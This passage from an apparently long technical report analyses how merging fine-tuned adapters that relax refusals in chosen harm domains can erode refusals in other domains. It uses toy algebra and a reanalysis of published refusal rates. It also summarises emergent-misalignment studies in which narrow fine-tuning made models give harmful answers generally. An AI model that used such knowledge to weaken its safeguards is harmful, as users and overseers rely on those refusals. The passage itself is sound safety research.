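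The smallest weights that give 1 on the chemistry prompt are (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, but they leak, giving 0.5 on the cybersecurity prompt. The selective weights, which give 1 on chemistry and 0 on cybersecurity, are (0, 1). Their length is 1, so they require a larger update. If the signal specific to chemistry is half as strong, so that a chemistry prompt is (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), the smallest weights give 0.8 on cybersecurity, and the selective weights are more than twice as long as the smallest. The more two domains have in common, the larger the leak and the larger the update needed to avoid it. Training tends to reach small updates first, and chemistry prompts alone don't push the weights any further.

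Research on emergent misalignment also suggests that fine-tuning can affect behavior outside its domain, since training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues first showed this by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws, after which the models gave toxic and harmful answers to general prompts. Secure code did not have this effect, nor did insecure code presented as educational. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect even with a single adapter of rank 1, so using a small adapter does not prevent it.

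Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured both the narrow and the general change. They trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,400 subtly harmful answers to innocent questions in one of four domains. Then they tested the model on new questions from that domain and on 24 general prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned, first with the harmful data alone and then with 5% of harmless examples mixed in:

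| Training domain | General questions | Same domain | General questions, mixed data | Same domain, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 51.6% | 0.3% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 22.7% | 0.8% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 51.7% | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 18.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions. After training on legal or security advice, misalignment was at least as common on general questions as in the training domain. Mixing in harmless examples removed most of the misalignment on general questions but left it intact in the training domain, so the model could learn a narrow change but didn't do so by default. Kaczér and colleagues chose the harmless examples for this purpose, using those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did.

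Another experiment added a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on the harmful training data. After medical training, this penalty cut general misalignment to 1.6%, but it also cut misalignment in the medical domain from 51.7% to 35.8%. Palette avoids much of this tradeoff because it requires activations to match the original model's only on prompts outside the target domain.

To explain this, Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen 2.5 32B on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other questions at the same or lower training loss. On test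 sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such gain was about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale.

Zhang and colleagues also compared activations before and after training. Activations on unrelated prompts shifted in largely the same directions as those on training prompts, and the match was closer for prompts that the original model already represented similarly to the training prompts. This fits the larger leaks between related domains in Palette. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results to mean that a model needs varied and clearly separable examples to learn where a change should not apply.

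Domains may also share the weights that produce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero the weights that support answers about one kind of harm, such as malware. This sharply reduced harmful answers about other kinds too, including hate speech and physical harm, even though they removed at most about 0.001% of the model's weights. An adapter that strengthened such weights for one domain could plausibly strengthen them for others. This is an inference, since deleting weights is different from training an adapter.

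The size of emergent misalignment is uncertain. Each figure from Kaczér and colleagues comes from a single training run, and their 24 general prompts are eight questions in three formats. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate, which accounts for much of the disagreement over whether mixing in harmless data prevents it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is brittle and sensitive to details such as the length of the training answers.

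The percentages also don't transfer directly to refusal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes answering harmful requests that a model used to decline from giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. A refusal adapter can learn from accurate, helpful answers that have none of the insecure code's hidden flaws. The harmless result with educational code suggests that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, so a chemistry adapter for cleared users need not make a model malicious. But the physical-safety adapter that Mushtaq and colleagues trained shows how extensive a general loss of refusal can be.

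## What does the arithmetic of merging guarantee?

Merging adapters adds their weights exactly. Their leaks add in a looser sense within a single weight matrix, where the combined leak has a simple upper limit, but this doesn't extend to the refusals of a whole model. Theorists have found conditions under which merged updates don't interfere, but refusal adapters are unlikely to meet them fully.

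### The limit for a single matrix

Let W be one of the model's matrices and let ΔW₁, …, ΔW_N be the updates from N adapters. An off-target prompt reaches this matrix as a vector of activations h. The original model puts out Wh and the merged model puts out Wh + ΔW₁h + … + ΔW_N h, so the two differ by the sum of the adapters' shifts. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, which gives

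‖ΔW₁h + … + ΔW_N h‖ ≤ ‖ΔW₁h‖ + … + ‖ΔW_N h‖ ≤ N × ε

where ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v and ε is the length of the longest single shift. Tan and colleagues derive this bound in their analysis of Palette. In the worst case, the leak grows in proportion to the number of adapters.

On the toy matrix's cybersecurity input, the two adapters' shifts are (0.2, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0), with lengths of 0.224 and 0.141. The merged shift can't be longer than the sum of those lengths, 0.365. It is (0.3, 0.1, 0.1), with a length of 0.332.

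How close a merge comes to the limit depends on the directions of the shifts. Ten shifts of length 0.1 add up to 1.0 if they all point the same way and to about 0.32 if they are at right angles, and they can also cancel out. Refusal adapters could well be near the worst case, because Palette trains every adapter to move activations away from refusal in its target domain. A leak is probably a weaker version of the same movement, so several leaks would reinforce each other.

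The same argument shows that interference in a target domain is limited. On a chemistry prompt, for example, the merged output differs from the output with the chemistry adapter alone by at most the sum of the lengths of the other adapters' shifts.

The inequality is always true, but it is useful only if the single shifts are small on the prompts that matter. Palette's training pushes them towards zero on off-target training prompts, but Tan and colleagues point out that a low training error doesn't establish that the shifts will be small on new prompts. The derivation also assumes that h is the same in the original and merged models, which requires that nothing earlier in the model has changed. The inequality concerns the output of one matrix, not the model's answer. Tan and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't guarantee unchanged refusals and that developers have to test behaviour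 directly.

### Adding the factors instead of the products

The bound applies to a merge that adds the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. A developer who adds the thin matrices before multiplying them also gets the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026), which deals with combining adapters from clients who each train on their own data, calls such terms "chimeric" because each pairs a matrix from one client with a matrix from another.

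In the toy example, the summed factors are B₁ + B₂ = (3, 1, 1) and A₁ + A₂ = (1, 1, 0.2). The merged update now shifts the output by the same vector, (3, 1, 1), for chemistry and hate-speech inputs. For a cybersecurity input, the shift is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), twice the leak from the correct merge. The problem grows quickly with more adapters, since ten of them give ten intended products and 90 cross terms.

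Tests of the separate adapters can't show how large the cross terms will be. Doubling B₁ and halving A₁ leaves the chemistry adapter unchanged but doubles the cross term B₁A₂ and halves the cross term B₂A₁. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging the factors separately typically lowered average performance by more than 10% compared with merging the products.

A developer can easily avoid this error by multiplying out each adapter before adding, or can keep the thin form by placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂. The product of these larger factors is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but the merged adapter has a higher rank.

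### Interaction through depth

Even a correct merge can produce effects that no single adapter has, because a model applies its matrices one after another. Suppose one adapter changes a matrix W₁ and another changes a later matrix W₂, with nothing nonlinear in between. The merged output for an input x is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂ΔW₁x + ΔW₂W₁x + ΔW₂ΔW₁x

Here W₂W₁x is the original output, and W₂ΔW₁x and ΔW₂W₁x are each the change one adapter makes on its own. The term ΔW₂ΔW₁x exists only in the merged model, because there the later adapter acts on activations that the earlier one has shifted.

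This extra term can cause a leak even when neither adapter leaks alone. Suppose an early layer outputs the activations (1, 0) for a cybersecurity prompt, and a later layer computes the refusal margin as twice the first activation, which gives 2. A chemistry adapter in the early layer changes the activations to (1, 0.5), but the later layer ignores the second activation, so the margin is still 2. A hate-speech adapter in the later layer subtracts four times the second activation from the margin. With only this adapter, the second activation is 0, so the margin is also 2. With both adapters, the margin is 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, which puts the model at the threshold between refusing and complying.

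A developer who tested each adapter alone would see no change in refusal on this prompt. The hate-speech adapter's shift on the original activations is also zero, so it would look safe by the measure in the single-matrix bound.

Nonlinear functions create further interactions, including between adapters that modify the same matrix. Many models contain units that output little or nothing until their input is high enough. Suppose one such unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes other inputs through unchanged, and its input on some prompt is −1. If either of two adapters adds 0.6 to that input on its own, the output stays at zero. Together they raise the input to 0.2, and the unit becomes active.

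Researchers who design merging methods have run into the same difficulty. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) describes a "merging covariate shift": some methods merge each layer using activation statistics from the separate models, but in the merged model that layer receives different activations because earlier layers have changed too. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) notes that layer-by-layer methods ignore interactions between layers, but proves that the errors in individual layers, plus an estimation error, limit how much merging can harm performance. Such limits can be very loose, though. If each layer could double the size of a shift, it could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers.

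Palette limits such interactions by placing each adapter in a single block of the model. But the refusal direction that the search selects for each domain determines the block, so adapters for two domains may end up in different blocks. Even within one block, the effects of adapters on different matrices may not add exactly.

### How small shifts become large leaks

Even if none of this happened and the adapters' effects on the refusal margin added exactly, refusals could still collapse in the merged model, because a model refuses only when its margin exceeds a threshold.

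A model that samples its answers may refuse a prompt on some attempts and comply on others. A common way to turn a margin m into a probability of refusal is the logistic function:

refusal probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 4 gives a refusal probability of 0.982, a margin of 2 gives 0.881, and a margin of 0 gives 0.5. If a cybersecurity prompt has a margin of 4 and two adapters each lower it by 2, either adapter alone brings the margin to 2 and reduces the refusal probability by 0.10. Both together bring the margin to 0 and reduce the probability by 0.48, nearly five times as much.

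For two adapters, the additive prediction and the interaction are:

additive prediction = original + (adapter 1 − original) + (adapter 2 − original)

interaction = merged − additive prediction

A developer can apply both formulas to margins or to refusal probabilities, and the results differ:

| | Original | Adapter 1 alone | Adapter 2 alone | Additive prediction | Merged | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
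| Margin | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal probability | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.780 | 0.500 | −0.280 |

The margin has no interaction, so the adapters aren't changing each other's effects inside the model. The interaction of −0.280 in the refusal rate comes entirely from the shape of the curve, which is nearly flat at high margins and steep near zero. An interaction in refusal rates is a real safety problem, but it isn't evidence that one adapter has altered how the other works.

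With many adapters, each can look almost harmless. Here each one lowers a margin of 4 by 1, which alone costs only three points of refusal:

| Number of adapters | Margin | Additive prediction for refusal | Merged refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.864 | 0.500 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.835 | 0.269 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.805 | 0.119 |

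The margin falls linearly, as the bound for a single matrix would suggest, but the refusal rate drops from 95% to 12%. A developer who added up the changes in refusal rate would expect it to be about 81%.

In a target domain, the additive prediction errs in the opposite direction. If a chemistry adapter has lowered the margin on a chemistry prompt from 4 to −4, the refusal probability is 1.8%. A hate-speech adapter that lowers the margin by another 2 can hardly reduce that probability further. But the hate-speech adapter alone would have reduced the original refusal probability by ten percentage points, so the additive prediction is about −8%, which is impossible.

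Margins give better predictions, provided the developer adds the changes for each prompt separately and converts the results to probabilities before averaging. The order matters because two sets of prompts can have the same average margin but different refusal rates. If every prompt has a margin of 4, the model refuses 98% of the time, but if half have a margin of 8 and half have a margin of 0, it refuses only 75% of the time. The developer can compute a margin from a language model's token probabilities. For example, Tan and colleagues add up the probabilities of a fixed set of refusal tokens at the start of the answer, and the log-odds of that sum, ln(p / (1 − p)), would serve as a margin.

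Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, use the same idea for the whole distribution over next tokens. They add the changes in the model's logits, which are its scores before conversion to probabilities. For each token, the predicted probability is then proportional to

(probability with adapter 1) × (probability with adapter 2) / (original probability)

For the cybersecurity prompt above, this gives 0.881² / 0.982 = 0.79 for refusing and 0.119² / 0.018 = 0.79 for complying. The two are equal, so the predicted refusal probability is 0.5, which agrees with the margin.

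Zhu and colleagues tested how well such predictions hold for adapters trained on ordinary tasks. They divided the gap between the merged model and the additive prediction by the distance the merged model moved from the original. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on coding prompts, this ratio was 0.4% when they paired a coding adapter with a random update of the same size, 2.5% with a maths adapter, and 8.5% with an adapter trained on safe responses. Adapters for related skills thus interacted more, but most of the movement was still additive.

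The ratio also depended on the prompts. It was 6.0 points higher for the coding and safety pair than for the coding and maths pair on coding prompts, but only 0.1 points higher on maths prompts. On a set of public coding prompts, the gap fell from 6.9 points to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the prompts in the template used to train the adapters. A companion study attributed this fall to larger effects from the individual adapters, which increase the ratio's denominator, rather than to a smaller interaction. These figures describe the first token of the answer, and the adapters weren't meant to relax refusals, but the results show that a merge can look additive on one set of prompts and not on another.

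### Weight disentanglement

Research on merging has a name for what a developer of refusal adapters wants. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call a model weight disentangled if each update affects only the inputs of its own task. Write θ₀ for the original weights, τ₁ and τ₂ for two updates, α₁ and α₂ for the strengths at which the developer adds them, and f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. Then f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) must equal

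- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1,
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2,
- f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to neither.

For refusal adapters, this means the merged model responds to chemistry prompts as if only the chemistry adapter were present, and to cybersecurity prompts as if there were no adapters. If the property held, merging would preserve every boundary, because it would rule out both leaks from a single adapter and interactions between adapters.

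To measure how far a model falls short, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define a disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of each task, and dist is 1 if the two models give different predictions and 0 if they agree. For instance, if adding the hate-speech adapter changes whether the model refuses on 4% of chemistry prompts, and adding the chemistry adapter changes it on 6% of hate-speech prompts, the error is 0.10.

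This error leaves out cybersecurity prompts because it averages only over the two tasks being merged, even though the definition also covers inputs that belong to neither task. A merged refusal model could have zero error and still comply with every request for malware. A safety team would have to add a term that compares the merged model with the original on off-target prompts. Because dist only registers changed predictions, the error also misses shifts in the margin that haven't crossed the threshold.

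Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks such as recognising cars, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. The error was small near the original weights and grew once the strengths exceeded 1. This partial separation seems to come from pretraining. Randomly initialised networks averaged 48.5% accuracy after they were fine-tuned on single tasks, but the merged network scored 5.5%, about the same as before any training.

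Tasks involving cars and digits are far easier to tell apart than harmful requests in neighbouring domains. Pretraining favours different representations for cars and digits, whereas safety training teaches a model to treat chemistry and hate-speech requests alike by refusing both.

### Making the effects add exactly

Interactions arise because a model's output is a curved function of its weights. For example, a model with one weight w and output w² has an output of 9 at w = 3. An update of 1 raises the output to 16, so the additive prediction for two such updates is 9 + 7 + 7 = 23. The merged output is 5² = 25, an interaction of 2. With updates of 0.1, the prediction is 10.22 and the merged output is 10.24, an interaction of only 0.02. Updates a tenth of the size produce a hundredth of the interaction, which is one reason small updates merge better.

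Linearised fine-tuning removes the curvature. It replaces the model with its tangent at the original weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. In the example, the tangent at 3 is 9 + 6τ, so two updates of 0.1 raise the output by 0.6 each and by 1.2 together. The developer trains and runs this linear version of the model, in which the effects of different updates on the output add exactly.

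The merged models of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues became more accurate as a result. The brackets show the average share of its single-task accuracy that each merged model kept:

| CLIP model | Original | Merged, ordinary fine-tuning | Merged, linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (ViT-B/32) | 48.4% | 71.4% (76.5%) | 76.5% (85.4%) |
| Largest (ViT-L/14) | 64.4% | 85.1% (88.8%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

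Even so, the smallest model lost about 15% of its single-task accuracy. Effects add exactly in a linearised model, so this loss can't come from interactions between updates. It must come from updates that affect each other's tasks, or from the researchers scaling the updates down to limit those effects. Linearisation also wouldn't correct a chemistry adapter that already affects cybersecurity refusals, and refusal would still depend on a threshold even though the margins add exactly.

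The linear formula also describes ordinary fine-tuning poorly. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the ordinary updates to the tangent (linear) approximation of the smallest model, merged accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. Theorems that assume linearity therefore don't automatically cover adapters trained in the usual way.

In a linearised model, a chemistry adapter with update τ has no effect on a cybersecurity prompt x exactly when τ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that this holds if the two tasks use entirely separate internal features. If the tasks share a feature, the update usually changes weights that the other task is sensitive to, and the guarantee fails. Liu and colleagues say complete separation is rare in practice. It seems especially unlikely for refusal, because Yeo and colleagues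 found refusal features shared across all seven of their harm categories.

Fine-tuning can encourage disentanglement, so it doesn't have to come from pretraining alone. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that favours orthogonal structure within each update, while *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) presents a penalty for linearised fine-tuning that doesn't need the other tasks' data. Palette's requirement to reproduce the original activations on off-target prompts serves a similar purpose. These methods reduce interference but don't rule it out.

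### How the damage grows

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, gives a bound that doesn't require a linear model. It limits how much the loss on one task rises when the developer adds the other tasks' updates at full strength. The main term is

½ ‖sum of the other tasks' updates‖²_H

The subscript H means the length is weighted by the curvature of the loss, so movement counts more in directions the task is sensitive to. Other terms account for imperfect training and changes in the curvature. If the loss is exactly quadratic and training has reached its minimum, those terms are zero and the formula gives the exact increase.

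Moayedikia applies this to the merged tasks, but the same approach can cover an off-target domain if its loss is defined as the departure from the original model's answers. That loss is zero before merging, and every adapter then counts as an update from another task. Suppose each of ten adapters alone causes a loss of 0.01. If all ten updates point in the same direction, the quadratic formula gives a merged loss of 1.0, a hundred times as much, because the combined update is ten times as long and the formula squares its length. If their effects don't overlap when weighted by curvature, the losses add up to 0.1. Updates that are orthogonal in the ordinary sense can still cause large losses, because ordinary angles ignore the curvature.

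The formula is more useful for understanding the risk than for predicting it. In a transformer experiment with three training seeds, Moayedikia's curvature measure rose with the damage from merging, but it predicted that damage no better than the length of the displacement alone.

### Related, unrelated and conflicting tasks

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove conditions under which merging works in a nonlinear transformer with only one layer and one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no classification that depends on a characteristic pattern in the input. A number α between −1 and 1 measures how similar two tasks' patterns are. It is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for contradictory ones.

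The merged model contains the first task's update at full strength and the second's at strength λ. Li and colleagues prove that it performs well on both tasks if α is at least zero and λ is at least 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. Unrelated tasks need the second update at about full strength, while aligned tasks need less because the first update already helps with the second task. For contradictory tasks, no value of λ gives a small error on both.

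They illustrated this with coloured images of digits, which a model had to classify as odd or even. In the aligned case, the colours gave the same hint about the answer in both datasets, while in the contradictory case the hint was reversed. These are the accuracies at the best value of λ, with the change from the separate models in brackets:

| Relation between tasks | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
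| Aligned | 95.6% (0.0) | 92.5% (−3.2) |
| Unrelated | 91.8% (−3.1) | 88.4% (−5.7) |
| Contradictory | 79.5% (−16.7) | 62.5% (−33.7) |

Adapters that relax refusal in overlapping domains resemble aligned tasks, so this theory predicts that the merged model will keep both relaxations. A contradictory pair might be one adapter that relaxes refusals about violence for a novelist and another that tightens refusals about crime, since many prompts involve both violence and crime.

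Alignment between tasks, however, makes boundaries harder to preserve. Li and colleagues also studied how to remove one task while keeping another, which is closer to relaxing one domain while protecting its neighbour. With unrelated tasks, subtracting the second update cut accuracy on that task to 50.3%, about chance, and left the first at 95.0%. With aligned tasks, the best setting still left accuracy on the second task at 90.5%. Their theorem guarantees success for aligned tasks only when α is small.

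Another of their theorems covers a new task outside the merge, assuming that the merged tasks' patterns are unrelated to each other and that the new task's pattern has an overlap γ with each of them. The merged model provably performs well on the new task if the sums of λγ and λγ² over the merged tasks both exceed 1 by some margin and no λ is too large. With an overlap of 0.6 and a strength of 2, one update gives sums of 1.2 and 0.72, so the second sum is too small. Two such updates give 2.4 and 1.44, which meets the condition.

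Li and colleagues present this as a benefit, since the merged model gains a skill that nobody trained. If the skill is complying with harmful requests, the same effect spreads compliance to a domain that no adapter targeted. At a strength of 1, the sum of λγ² can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to plain addition. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a merge that doesn't meet it may still be unsafe.

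## What happens when adapters that relax different domains are merged?

Since the mathematics can't guarantee that a merged model keeps its refusals, developers have to rely on experiments. In the most informative one, Tan and colleagues merged their Palette adapters in pairs. The merged models still refused most off-target prompts, but they complied with more of them than models with one adapter did. Some pairs complied with many more than the two adapters' separate results would suggest.

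### Five merged pairs

The experiment used the five GenHarm domains: violence, hate, disinformation, sexual content and illegal activity. Tan and colleagues took the adapters they had trained for single domains and added the updates for two of them to the model's weights, with no further training. They tested five pairs. Each pair leaves three off-target domains, so there are 15 off-target results per model. These are the average refusal rates in off-target domains:

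| Model | Original model | One adapter | Two adapters | Lowest result with two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 94.7% | 83.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 77.8% |

Going from one adapter to two tripled the average leak in Llama 2, from 5 points to 16. It doubled the leak in Llama 3.1 and barely changed it in Qwen.

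For a user with clearance in both domains, the merge worked well. The average refusal rate in the target domains was 8.8% in Llama 2, 12.9% in Llama 3.1 and 16.4% in Qwen, close to the rate of about 12% with single adapters. The merged models' average score on MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by less than three points, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the leaks.

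Tan and colleagues describe their results more favourably than their tables support. They give the example of merging the hate and disinformation adapters in Llama 2, which cut refusal in those domains to 6.6% and 12.2% "while other safety boundaries remain intact". That is nearly right for this pair, since the model still refused 96.4% of violence prompts, 94.7% of sexual prompts and 90.7% of illegal-activity prompts. But this pair had the least spillover into other domains of the five pairs in all three models. When they merged the violence and hate adapters instead, Llama 2 complied with more than a third of illegal-activity prompts, all of which it had originally refused.

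Tan and colleagues used the same mild pair for a visual check, projecting the activations of many prompts onto a two-dimensional map. The hate and disinformation prompts moved into the region where the model complies, while the other domains stayed where they were. They conclude that their design "effectively eliminates mutual interference" between merged adapters, although their own mathematical analysis shows that some interference can remain. Such a map shows where whole clusters lie, so it would be easy to miss a leak in which only one prompt in 20 crossed over. The maps also place the disinformation shift at layer 13 and the hate shift at layer 14, so the hate adapter works on activations that the disinformation adapter has already changed.

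A fourth table of merged results, for Qwen 2.5 7B, contains an error. Its refusal rates for the original model and for two of the five pairs match those for Llama 3.1 in every digit. The original model's rates also differ from those that Tan and colleagues give for Qwen 2.5 7B elsewhere, but match their other table for Llama 3.1. The numbers were therefore probably copied from the Llama table into the Qwen table, in which case the Llama results would be unaffected.

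### More than the sum of two leaks

Two merged adapters should cause more spillover than one even if they don't interact, so the merged model should be compared with the additive prediction. Llama 2 originally refused 100% of illegal-activity prompts. The violence adapter alone lowered that rate by 24.1 points and the hate adapter alone by 1.2 points, so the additive prediction is 74.7%. The merged model refused 64.8%, an interaction of −9.9 points.

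Tan and colleagues don't make this comparison. The predictions in the next table are a new calculation from their published rates, and anyone who wants to rely on them should recheck them. Each entry is the average refusal rate over a pair's three off-target domains, with the additive prediction in brackets:

| Merged adapters | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 77.6% (85.0%) | 82.9% (78.9%) | 86.1% (82.8%) |
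| Hate and disinformation | 93.9% (94.7%) | 92.2% (87.9%) | 95.3% (92.5%) |
| Disinformation and sexual content | 82.3% (93.5%) | 70.9% (85.9%) | 87.5% (89.4%) |
| Sexual content and illegal activity | 86.2% (87.4%) | 81.2% (79.5%) | 89.5% (86.0%) |
| Illegal activity and violence | 79.5% (93.1%) | 83.4% (80.2%) | 93.1% (89.8%) |
| Average | 83.9% (90.7%) | 82.1% (82.5%) | 90.3% (88.1%) |

On average, merged Llama 2 models refused 7 points less than predicted, merged Llama 3.1 models about as much as predicted, and merged Qwen models 2 points more. So merging did not consistently make leaks worse than additive. Llama 3.1 had one large exception to its average. The model that merged the disinformation and sexual content adapters refused 15 points less than predicted, while four other pairs produced models that refused somewhat more.

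That pair is the only one that fell below the prediction in all three models. Here are its results in full:

| Model | Off-target domain | Original model | Disinformation adapter | Sexual-content adapter | Additive prediction | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Violence | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| | Hate | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 84.9% |
| | Illegal activity | 100% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 85.7% | 77.8% |
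| Llama 3.1 8B | Violence | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| | Hate | 100% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| | Illegal activity | 100% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 85.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Violence | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| | Hate | 99.1% | 93.4% | 91.3% | 85.6% | 83.4% |
| | Illegal activity | 96.3% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 88.5% | 92.6% |

Developers should worry most about the case in the first row. Llama 2 refused every violence prompt with the sexual-content adapter and 98.8% with the disinformation adapter, so both adapters would have passed a test for spillover into violence. With the two merged, it complied with nearly one violence prompt in six. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they merged the illegal-activity and violence adapters in Llama 2. The model refused 100% of hate prompts with either adapter alone, but only 91.5% with the two merged. It refused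 98.9% and 95.6% of sexual prompts with the single adapters, and 71.6% with the two merged.

### How much of this is noise?

The number of test prompts limits how much a single result can show. The split that Tan and colleagues describe would leave about 190 GenHarm test prompts per domain. But most of the refusal rates in the Llama tables match whole numbers of refusals out of smaller totals: 83 for violence, 106 for hate, 98 for disinformation, 95 for sexual content and 54 for illegal activity. For example, the 73.5% for violence in Llama 3.1 is 61 out of 83. The test sets therefore seem to have been about half the size that split implies.

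With so few prompts, a single interaction has to be larger than roughly ten points to stand out from sampling error. Seven of the 45 interactions are that large. In six of these, the merged model refused less than predicted, and five of the six come from the disinformation and sexual-content pair in the two Llama models. In the seventh, Llama 3.1 refused 82.7% of disinformation prompts after the violence and hate merge, more than the predicted 72.5%. None of the 15 interactions in Qwen reaches ten points, but in 13 of them the model refused more than predicted, which is unlikely to be chance alone.

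The results aren't independent either, because each adapter appears in two pairs. One unusual adapter could distort the results for both. Tan and colleagues averaged every result over three runs but don't report how much the runs differed.

In all three models, pairs that leaked more than predicted mostly also relaxed their target domains further than the single adapters had, and pairs that leaked less than predicted relaxed them less. Across the 15 merges, the correlation between these two differences is about 0.73. In Llama 3.1, merging the disinformation and sexual-content adapters cut refusal of disinformation from 15.3% to 3.1% and of sexual content from 15.7% to 5.3%. In Qwen, all ten target-domain refusal rates were higher after merging than with the single adapter.

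This suggests that merging partly changes how strongly the adapters push the model away from refusal overall, on target and off-target prompts alike. If two adapters partly cancel each other, as they may in Qwen, the model stays a little more restricted in the target domains and a little safer in the others. It is unclear why the disinformation and sexual content adapters reinforce each other so strongly in the Llama models. The two subjects aren't obviously related, and Tan and colleagues don't discuss this pair.

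### An interaction or only a threshold?

The gaps could come from real interactions inside the model or only from the threshold effect, in which case the adapters' effects on the refusal margin add exactly. For example, it is hard to tell which explains the violence result for Llama 3.1. Each adapter alone made the model comply with 4 of the 83 prompts. Adding these counts predicts 8 for the merged model, but it complied with 22.

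To test addition on the margin scale, one can convert each refusal rate into its log-odds, add the changes and convert the result back. A refusal rate of 95.2% corresponds to a margin of 2.99. The difficulty lies in the original model, which refused all 83 prompts, because a rate of exactly 100% corresponds to an infinite margin. The true rate must be slightly lower, and the prediction depends heavily on how much lower:

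| Assumed refusal rate of the original model | Margin | Predicted margin after merging | Predicted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.89 | 2.08 | 88.9% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.38 | 79.9% |
| 99.3% | 4.95 | 1.02 | 73.5% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.93 | 28.2% |

If the true refusal rate is 99.3%, the prediction matches the observed 73.5%, so the result can be explained without any interaction between the adapters. Tan and colleagues report a 99.3% refusal rate for the same model on GenHarm as a whole in another experiment. They don't report a rate for violence prompts there, and the test set is far too small to show whether 99.3% is right for them. A model with a true refusal rate of 99.3% would refuse all 83 prompts 56% of the time, and even one with a true rate of 96.5% would do so about 5% of the time.

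The match is probably partly luck. With the same assumption, the calculation predicts that the merged model would refuse 42% of hate prompts and 54% of illegal-activity prompts, but it refused 69% and 70%. The calculation fails more clearly for the violence and hate pair, where it predicts that the merged model would refuse 41% of illegal-activity prompts. That model refused 79.6%, exactly what adding the changes in refusal rate predicts.

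One likely reason is that the calculation gives every prompt in a domain the same margin. In practice, a few prompts may be close to the threshold and the rest far above it, so two adapters could make the model comply with the same few. If each adapter alone makes the model comply with the same 5 prompts out of 100, the additive prediction for refusal is 90%, but the merged model may still refuse 95%. This overlap could also hide an interaction, so the adapters may affect each other even when the merged model matches the prediction.

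Separating these explanations would require each prompt's margin in the original model, the two single-adapter models and the merged model. Tan and colleagues publish only the totals. For a developer deciding whether to release the merged model, the cause matters less than the outcome. The model refused 95% of violence prompts with either adapter alone, but only 73.5% with the two merged.

### Compared with steering

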